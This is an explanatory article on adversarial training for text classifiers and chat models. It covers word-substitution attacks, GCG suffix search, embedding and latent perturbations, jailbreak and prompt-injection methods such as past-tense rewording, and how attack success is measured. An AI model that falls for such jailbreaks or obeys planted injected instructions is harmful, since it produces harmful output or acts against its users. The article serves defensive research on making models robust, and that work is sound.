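# Adversarial training for language models: attack schedules, self-paced selection of examples, and limits against adaptive attackers

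## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more robust by training it on inputs generated to make it fail. An attack searches for changed inputs that the current model handles incorrectly, and training then adjusts the model to handle them correctly. The method began with image classifiers. Researchers now also apply it to text classifiers, which label passages, and to chat models, which write free-form answers.

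Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used their program TextFooler to attack a small neural network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One sentence was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The network's label flipped, though the meaning barely changed. On full-length film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

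In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe chat models that refuse a harmful request but answer it once the user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. They also tested Llama 3 8B, an open chat model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests. When they made each request plainly several times, the model gave a harmful answer to 33 of them. It gave harmful answers to 98 when the prompts came from a second model, which starts from a harmful answer and writes a natural-sounding prompt that could lead to it.

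### The objective and its two loops

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct answer. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The perturbation δ is the attacker's change to the input, and the perturbation set Δ contains every change the attacker may make. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the data.

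The inner maximisation attacks the model by searching Δ for the perturbation that most raises the loss on a given input. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbations found. Training alternates between the two, so each round attacks the updated model.

The standard search is projected gradient descent. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss; the attack itself climbs.) Each step is

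$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta;x^{t},y))\big)$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes, α is the step size, and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it.

A made-up classifier takes two numbers, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.30, 0.20) has the correct label positive and a score of 0.40, so the classifier gets it right. Δ allows each number to move by at most 0.15, and the step size α is 0.10. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient at this input is (−0.80, 0.40), so the loss rises if the first number falls and the second grows. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient and moves the input to (0.20, 0.30), which lowers the score to 0.10, still positive. A second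 step would lead to (0.10, 0.40), but both numbers would then be 0.20 away from their original values, so the projection pulls the input back to (0.15, 0.35). The score is now −0.05, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

The outer loop then computes the gradient of the loss at (0.15, 0.35) with respect to the weights. One update at a learning rate of 1 moves them from (2, −1) to about (2.08, −0.82). The score at the perturbed point rises to 0.02, which makes the predicted label correct again. This corner is also the worst permitted point for the new weights, so no perturbation in Δ can now flip the predicted label.

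That last inference holds because the toy model is linear. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point and the search may stop short of the worst perturbation, so the inference is no longer guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, a gradient descent step computed at the exact worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on perturbed inputs still fell steadily in their experiments on images.

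Both loops come from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the fast gradient sign method to compute each perturbation in a single step, and gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. Their network's error rate on perturbed handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it above 86%. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to searching a set of noisy inputs for the hard examples. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with several and added the min-max objective, which came from earlier work in robust optimisation.

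### Text classifiers and chat models

For an image, Δ allows each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount. Text is discrete, so "x + δ" means an edited passage, unless the attack changes the embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. TextFooler defines its perturbation set by rules. Each replacement must be among the 50 nearest synonyms of the original word and have the same part of speech, and the edited text's similarity to the original must stay above a threshold.

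These rules are meant to ensure that an edit doesn't change the correct label, a condition nobody can state exactly. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and edited film-review sentences, and the two labels agreed in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, a change in the classifier's answer may have been justified. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) treats this as a central difficulty for text and cites one set of attacks in which 56.5% changed the sentence's meaning. Restricting the attacker to changing single characters only partly helps, because one changed letter can produce a different word.

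According to Hu and colleagues, a classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Someone attacking a chat model therefore doesn't need to preserve a prompt's meaning or stay close to an original. A perturbation set is still useful for training because the search for attacks needs a defined space, but the model must also withstand attacks outside that set.

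The loss changes accordingly. In their version it is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)$$

The inner loop looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and the outer loop pushes both probabilities the other way. Because a model could satisfy this by refusing everything, the training objective also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

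Attacks on chat models include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get harmful output that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails among the possible results. The model should refuse a jailbreak, but under prompt injection it should carry on with the user's task and ignore the planted instruction.

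### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on the same inputs after a stated attack has perturbed them. Some papers on text, including *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), call this accuracy under attack. BERT's 90.9% and 13.6% on film reviews are its clean and robust accuracy. Any attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation in Δ.

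Free-form answers have no single correct label, and evaluations of chat models therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. A judge decides what counts: a person, a list of refusal phrases or, most often now, another language model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes two ways of counting when the attacker makes N attempts at each harmful request g in a set G:

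$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J(r_{g,n};g)\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{n\le N}J(r_{g,n};g)$$

The judge J returns 1 if the model's answer r fulfils the original request g, and 0 otherwise. The first rate is the average of J over all attempts. The second is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first rate is 10%, while the second is 88% with 20 attempts per request.

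Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the counterpart of clean accuracy for a chat model. Hu and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution. Llama 3 8B's compliance rate fell from 66.0% to 46.4% after continuous adversarial training, which perturbs token embeddings. An attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible result.

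### Access, adaptation and gradient masking

What an attacker can try depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues define three levels:

- White-box access gives the attacker the weights, the internal states and the gradients.
- Black-box access with scores gives only the model's outputs and their probabilities. TextFooler works at this level: it deletes words one at a time and watches how far the classifier's confidence drops.
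- Black-box access to generations gives the final text and nothing else, which is the position of an ordinary user with a chat window.

Attacks also differ in whether they are tailored to the defence. A static attack, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts, was fixed before the defence existed or is reused without change. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it. An attack can use a lot of compute without being adaptive. GCG, a widely used method, makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to search for a 20-token adversarial suffix, a string of tokens appended to the request. It is still not adaptive if the evaluator runs it unchanged against a new defence.

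Nasr and colleagues hold that a convincing evaluation must assume an adaptive attacker with a large computing budget, because defenders in computer security assume that the attacker knows the system. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day, even if it made the attack require more computation. An evaluator with a smaller budget can still publish a useful result if the budget is reported alongside it.

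Gradient masking makes adaptive attacks necessary. It occurs when a defence misleads gradient-based attacks, so the model appears robust although its failures remain. Suppose that, before the weight update, the toy classifier had rounded each input number to the nearest 0.05 as a defence. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point, and the evaluation records no failure. But rounding leaves (0.15, 0.35) unchanged, and the classifier still mislabels it. An attacker who knew about the rounding could find such failures by ignoring it when computing gradients, or by trying random points.

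A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that lowers accuracy more suggests that the white-box attack isn't working properly. The image classifier of Mądry and colleagues showed the expected order, with 50.0% accuracy under seven steps of white-box projected gradient descent and 64.2% under a black-box version that used the gradients of a separately trained copy. Their networks trained on large single-step perturbations learned to handle that one attack but showed no robustness to the multi-step version.

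### What a robustness figure depends on

An attack success rate depends on the attack, the budget and the judge as well as the model, and changing any one of them can change the result greatly. The judge's effect is the least obvious. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) ran five attacks on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and varied the language model used as the judge. The table shows one of its results alongside others from the work above.

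| Model | What changed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film reviews | Words to replace: chosen at random, or ranked by importance (same share of words) | Robust accuracy 68.3% or 11.5% | Jin and colleagues |
| Image classifier | Attack steps: 1, 7 or 20 | Robust accuracy 56.1%, 50.0% or 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B after continuous adversarial training | Attack: GCG, or prompts from the second model | Attack success 4% or 88% | Hu and colleagues |
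| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Judging model: Qwen or Gemma | Attack success 6% or 88% | *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* |

Each figure in the last row comes from a separate run in which the judging model also took part in the attack, so the spread reflects differences in both how the judges guided the search and how they scored the outcome. The paper's proposed scoring method narrows the spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the attack, which is still wide enough to reverse many published comparisons.

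A judge's mistakes can distort a comparison between two models even when it scores both. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests against one model and 20% against another. If the judge detects half of the first model's harmful answers, perhaps because they are oddly phrased, but 90% of the second's, the reported rates are 15% and 18%, and the weaker model appears safer. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

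Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, turn these problems into two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, so an any-of-20 rate should not be compared with a single-attempt rate. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of that quantity, which requires the judge's verdicts to reflect the evaluator's definition of harm. Using more test prompts would reduce sampling error but fix neither problem.

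## How the training attacks are generated

Training repeats the inner maximisation for thousands of inputs, so the search has to be quick. Projected gradient descent is quick enough for images, and it works on them because changing a pixel's brightness slightly still gives a valid image. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. The search can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding, but the vocabulary has only finitely many embeddings, and a gradient step almost never lands on one of them.

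Suppose a made-up vocabulary has two-number embeddings, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.7, 0.5), and the loss rises as the first number falls and the second grows. A signed step of 0.1 from "good" leads to (0.9, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any word. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding to it undoes the attack. A step of 0.2 ends nearer to "fine", but the gradient at "good" only describes the loss close to "good" and may not predict the loss at "fine" correctly.

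Searching over words directly avoids the rounding problem, but the search space is very large. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with N words, each with M possible substitutes, has (M+1)^N − 1 altered versions. An adversarial suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible values. Attack generators therefore either search a tiny part of the space of real tokens or perturb the model's internal vectors instead.

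### Word substitution for classifiers

Word-substitution training changes words in labelled passages as TextFooler does, then trains the model on each successful rewording with the original label. Early searches could need tens of thousands of forward passes (runs of the model on an input) to find one such rewording. According to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), earlier word-level training used only a limited number of examples, generated in advance, because attacks were slow.

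Part of the cost comes from deciding which words to replace first. TextFooler's word-by-word deletions can take hundreds of passes on a long review. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, scores all the words at once from the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding eᵢ:

$$I(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta;x,y)\rVert_1$$

This needs one forward pass and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients.

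In this example with invented figures, a classifier gives the sentence "A dull plot, rescued by superb acting", labelled positive, a 0.93 probability of being positive. "Superb" has the highest importance score and "rescued" the next highest. A2T looks up the nearest synonyms of "superb" in a precomputed list. It drops candidates with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by DistilBERT, a small language model. It runs the classifier on the rest and keeps "grand", which lowers the probability to 0.71. It then replaces "rescued" with "salvaged", which lowers the probability to 0.46. The classifier now predicts negative, so A2T adds "A dull plot, salvaged by grand acting" to the training set as a positive example. The search tried at most 40 of the sentence's roughly 1.8 billion possible variants, assuming 20 synonyms per word.

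A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews and TextFooler took 17,268, or about 6 and 17 seconds per review. Even six seconds is too slow to attack every input before every weight update. Yoo and Qi instead generate attacks once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), and only for 20% of the examples. The weights change during the epoch, so by its end the model is training on attacks generated against outdated weights.

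The method still helped against altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 of these texts, and a BERT trained with A2T labelled over 70% of them correctly on two of their datasets. This static attack is an easier test than a fresh search against the trained model. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran such a search in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, using a genetic algorithm to choose synonyms. Under this attack, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 38.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8% after adversarial fine-tuning. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights steadily away from their pretrained values, and argued that the model was losing general knowledge of language that would have made it more robust. Adding a term that rewards the model for retaining its pretrained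 features raised accuracy under attack to 77.2%.

Word substitution fails when a replacement changes the meaning of the sentence. Yoo and Qi tried a variant in which BERT proposes replacements that fit the context. These read more fluently, but BERT could replace "superb" with "terrible" before "acting", which would leave the sentence with the wrong label. That may be why this variant tended to lower clean accuracy, while the synonym version sometimes raised it.

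### Embedding perturbations for encoder models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, perturbed embeddings instead of generating text. They doubted that anyone could construct label-preserving word swaps without human checks, since a word's meaning depends on its context, and they wanted only the effect of adversarial training. FreeLB works on encoder models such as BERT, which turn text into vectors for a classifier. It adds a perturbation δ to a sentence's embeddings, starting from random noise, and refines it with K steps of projected gradient descent, keeping its size within a bound ε.

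The backward pass in each step can also provide the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Standard adversarial training uses the weight gradient only at the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K points along the path before making one update, so each update trains on K perturbed copies of each sentence. These copies are vectors that don't correspond to any actual sentence, and each update takes K forward and backward passes instead of one.

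Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve clean accuracy, and BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. They also call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no edit produces. That holds only if ε is large enough for the attacker to turn one word's embedding into another's.

ALUM, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extends the idea to pretraining, where a model learns by guessing masked words. Its objective is

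$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,l(f(x;\theta),y)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where x now stands for the embeddings, f for the model's prediction and l for the loss. The first term is ordinary training. The second compares the prediction on perturbed embeddings with the model's own prediction on the clean ones, not with the label y. This suits masked words, because several words can often fill the same gap and the label records only one of them. The weight α, which is 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning, sets how strongly ALUM penalises a change in prediction.

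ALUM takes a single gradient step from random noise, which adds two forward passes and one backward pass and makes each training step about 1.5 times as long. Liu and colleagues used it for the second half of BERT's million pretraining steps. The resulting model scored 90.8 on a question-answering test. Standard pretraining scored 88.5, or 89.6 when run longer to match ALUM's training time, so about half of ALUM's gain came from the extra computation.

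Later tests on more tasks gave more mixed results. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied embedding perturbations to BERT. Its score rose by 1.2 points on sentiment classification but fell by 3.4 on HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning. On HellaSWAG, the perturbations changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did. They mostly caused errors in the small classifier on top, so the encoder learned little from them. Wu and colleagues then added a term to the search for perturbations that pushes the encoder's output away from its original direction. This raised the HellaSWAG score to 40.5, compared with 39.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

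### Suffix search for chat models

With chat models, the search targets a particular harmful answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first adversarial training method that clearly worked, after simpler attempts by others had failed. The method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), generates its attacks with GCG, the suffix search introduced above.

GCG uses the gradient to estimate roughly how each possible replacement token, at every position in the suffix, would change the probability of the harmful answer. It then samples 512 promising replacements, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the best. The result is always a string that someone could type. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one full search takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Generating eight new suffixes for each of 500 weight updates would occupy that GPU for 55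 days.

R2D2 saves time by never starting from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts with their suffixes, draws eight for each weight update, and improves each by only five GCG steps. The suffixes return to the pool and become stronger over many updates, while the model changes underneath them. To keep the pool varied, R2D2 resets 20% of it every 50 updates. The training loss has three parts:

$$L=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;L_{\text{SFT}}$$

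Here x is a prompt with its suffix, and t is the harmful answer that GCG optimizes the suffix to produce. The away term makes t less likely, the toward term makes a fixed refusal more likely, and L_SFT is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, against GCG's suffix search for 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chat model from Meta. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The training attacks were all suffixes, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

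### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept the structure of this loss and replaced the search. Their attacker adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and takes ten signed gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely. Each δᵢ must stay within a radius of 5% to 10% of the average size of the model's token embeddings. There is no shortlist and no rounding, because the result does not have to be text. The weights then minimise

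$$L_{\text{adv}}\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

averaged over the training data. L_adv is the loss given earlier, with one term that pushes the model towards a refusal and one that pushes it away from the harmful answer. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The second part is the utility term, in which (x_u, y_u) is an ordinary request with its answer from UltraChat, a public set of conversations.

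The away term is log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. R2D2 instead uses −log(1 − p), whose gradient is p/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p, so it fades once the harmful answer becomes unlikely, while the gradient of log p doesn't. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the R2D2 version and couldn't find a setting that made the model both robust and usable. Their own version can keep lowering log p without limit, so they added cut-off values to the toward and away terms to prevent over-optimisation.

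They fine-tuned five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against the fine-tuned Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and on 40% against the R2D2 model. It still succeeded often against Phi-3 and Mistral. A variant that replaces the utility data with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities blocked every attack they ran on Phi-3. In further tests on Gemma, a small Google model, one gradient step gave about as much robustness as ten but reduced usefulness slightly more.

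The training data limits what models can learn from this method. Nearly all the harmful requests were commands such as "Tell me how to…", and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, like the R2D2 model, refused requests in that form but complied when the same requests began "Could you please…". The ten steps search for the worst small change to a given request, but a polite rewording is a large change in embedding space.

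### Latent adversarial training

An attack can also start further inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into an early part f, which turns the prompt into hidden activations, and a later part g, which turns these into an answer. The attacker perturbs the activations in between:

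$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

where ỹ is the harmful answer. Their reasoning is that hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so an attack there may reach directly the internal processes that produce harmful answers, whatever wording would normally set them off.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B Chat), each within its own bound. They perturb only the prompt's positions, not the answer's. Earlier versions of latent training were untargeted, meaning that the attacker only tried to make the correct answer less likely. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two, training against untargeted attacks protected the model about as well as training against targeted ones for some jailbreaks, but much less well for others.

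For Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared refusal training without attacks to refusal training with both embedding and latent perturbations. PAIR's success rate was 14.3% without the perturbations and 3.3% with them, and GCG's was 3.9% and 0.9%. Because both kinds of perturbation were added together, the comparison can't show how much the latent ones add to the embedding ones. An automated judge scored the answers, and the researchers estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the answers it marked as harmful were not, so the true success rates may be lower.

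Unlike a text attack, the method requires choosing which layers to perturb and how large a perturbation to allow at each. Sheshadri and colleagues made both choices by trial and error. The perturbation may also produce a hidden state that no prompt can produce, in which case training effort is wasted on a failure that cannot occur.

### Comparing the costs

| Generator | What it perturbs | Reported cost of the attack | Source |
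|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | One forward pass per word for the ranking alone; 17 seconds per review | Yoo and Qi |
| A2T | Words | One forward and one backward pass for the ranking, then one forward pass per candidate; 6 seconds per review | Yoo and Qi |
| FreeLB | Embeddings | K forward and K backward passes, which also supply the weight gradients | Zhu and colleagues |
| ALUM | Embeddings | Two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass | Liu and colleagues |
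| R2D2 | Suffix tokens | 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Continuous adversarial training | Embeddings | 10 forward and 10 backward passes | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Latent and embedding perturbations combined | Hidden layers and embeddings | Whole training run: 9 times refusal training without attacks (R2D2: 6,558 times) | Sheshadri and colleagues |

The R2D2 figure matches five GCG steps of 513 forward passes each. One R2D2 training example takes 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes as one in continuous adversarial training. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the ratio in computing time is closer to 86.

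Ratios for whole training runs are less reliable. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 uses 299 times as much compute as their method, but they assume 2,000 updates with batches of 256, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight suffixes refreshed in each. Sheshadri and colleagues' pass counts imply that R2D2 needs more than 700 times as many passes as latent training, but they measured only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. GPUs can process many candidate suffixes in parallel, which may account for some of the difference. The gap is large enough by any of these measures to determine which method a university laboratory can run.

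Continuous adversarial training has therefore become the usual starting point for chat models, and R2D2 now serves mainly as a baseline. FreeLB and ALUM date from when most language models were encoders, but continuous adversarial training still uses their embedding attack, now with a harmful answer as the target. Word substitution is still used for text classifiers. Newer work on chat models has returned to using real text alongside perturbed embeddings. For instance, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues trains on both jailbreak prompts and perturbed embeddings. Hu and colleagues sample natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion model, and other groups train a separate model to write the attacks.

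### Why untypeable perturbations can stop typed attacks

A user can only type tokens and can't send a chat model the vectors that continuous adversarial training produces. With the radii that Xhonneux and colleagues used, most typed attacks fall outside the region around each prompt that the training covers. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length, at right angles to each other, are about 1.4 times that length apart, far beyond a radius of 5% or 10% of that length. A suffix isn't in the region at all, because it adds new embeddings and leaves the original ones unchanged.

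The protection must therefore come from generalisation. Small shifts in every token's embedding and an added suffix plausibly work in the same way, by pushing the internal state from which the model starts its answer towards compliance. If the two attacks lead to similar states, a model that has learned to refuse under the first may also resist the second.

Xhonneux and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for such a link. When they fine-tuned Gemma with the same data and loss but no attacks, its robustness didn't improve, so learning the refusals was not enough. They also tested versions of Gemma against embedding attacks and GCG, and the losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from just four versions of one model. The correlation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other models or about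 attacks that reword the whole request.

### A theoretical analysis and its regulariser

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026), Fu and Wang gave what they describe as the first theoretical account of continuous adversarial training. They replace the chat model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information across tokens. The prompt becomes a list of N solved examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), all following the same hidden linear rule, plus a new input whose y the model must predict. The model multiplies each xᵢ by an embedding matrix W before attention combines them.

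During training, the attacker may move every example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker may instead move the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a typed suffix. The theory thus keeps the mismatch between training and use. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly, and prove that the expected error R of the resulting model under the suffix attack satisfies

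$$R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on the error caused by perturbing inputs. This result formalizes the claim that embedding perturbations protect against typed attacks.

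The result is weaker than it first appears because W is learned in training with ε, and the bound doesn't account for how W's singular values change with ε. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction also shrinks towards zero as ε grows with W held fixed. No suffix can change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model also ignores its prompt, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The 𝒪(1) term, which doesn't shrink with ε, allows for the resulting error.

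The bound also suggests a change to the training. Consider two singular values that add up to 4, with ε = 1. If they are 1 and 3, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) equals 82/2 = 41. If both are 2, it equals 32/17, or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a regulariser, a penalty on unequal singular values in the chat model's embedding matrix:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is their mean and β sets the strength of the penalty. It added between about 90 and 200 seconds to training runs that had taken 336 to 988 seconds.

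They tested it on six chat models. The table gives results for continuous adversarial training without the regulariser, then with it. The win rate, corrected for length, is the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judging model rated the trained model's answer above that of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate (higher is better) | GCG success, % | PAIR success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.7 → 65.1 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 |
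| Mistral 7B | 15.8 → 29.1 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.5 → 65.8 | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7 → 29.7 | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1 → 74.1 | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 40.4 | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 |

Fu and Wang conclude that the regulariser improves the balance between robustness and usefulness. The Llama 2 results support this conclusion best, as attacks succeeded far less often and the win rate fell by less than two points. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but also easier to attack. Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points, while its robustness to each of the two attacks improved by about one point. BEAST, another suffix attack, succeeded against it more often (9.0%, up from 4.4%).

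Fu and Wang also changed the weight of the adversarial loss, from 0.5 in the standard method to 0.1 in the regularised one. Lowering that weight should by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0, neither usefulness nor robustness followed a steady trend, and GCG's success rate on Vicuna ranged from 12% to 30%. A run with the weight at 0.1 and β at zero would separate the two effects, but their reported comparisons don't include one.

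## Scheduling the strength of the attack

The settings of an attack generator determine how strong its attacks are, and developers can change those settings as training goes on. Four of them matter most:

- The number of search steps determines how close the attack gets to the worst perturbation in Δ.
- The radius determines how large Δ is.
- The suffix length, in suffix attacks on chat models, determines how many tokens the attacker controls.
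- The regeneration interval determines how old the attacks are when the model trains on them. An attack found against earlier weights is usually weaker against the current ones.

Most schedules start with a weak attack and strengthen it, which saves computation. Eight rounds in which the number of search steps rises evenly from 15 to 64 take 38% fewer steps in total than eight rounds at 64. Using weaker attacks early may do little harm, because the weights change quickly at that stage and a precisely computed worst case is soon out of date. Starting weak may also make training more stable, since a model that still gets many unperturbed inputs wrong can't learn much from the worst versions of them.

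The main objection is that a model can learn to resist a weak attack without becoming robust to stronger ones. The training loss still falls as expected, and nothing in the training loop reveals the problem.

A schedule could reach the usual robustness with less computation, or higher robustness with the same computation. Researchers need to compare the schedule with a run at full strength throughout to test for a saving, and with a constant-strength run that uses the same total computation to test for a gain in robustness. Few experiments on schedules include the second comparison.

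### Schedules for image classifiers

Researchers first tried such schedules on image classifiers. In 2018, Cai and colleagues proposed curriculum adversarial training, which begins with few steps of projected gradient descent and adds more when the model's accuracy against the current attack stops improving. Training also keeps mixing in examples from the weaker attacks so that the model stays robust to them.

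Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength, because ten steps may take one image to its worst perturbation and leave another far from it. They measured instead how much the attack still had to gain:

$$c(x^t)=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^t-x,\;g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta;x^t,y)$$

Here x is the clean image, xᵗ is the perturbed image after t steps, and ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel. The value c is how much the loss could still rise inside Δ if the gradient stayed constant, so it reaches zero when the search has converged. The search stops for each image once c drops below a threshold that falls to zero over the course of training. Wang and colleagues found that well-converged attacks improved robustness late in training but weren't needed early on.

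Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, stops the attack at or shortly after the first step that makes the model misclassify the image. Attacks get stronger during training without a preset schedule, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool. The main benefit was higher clean accuracy, while robustness stayed close to that of standard adversarial training.

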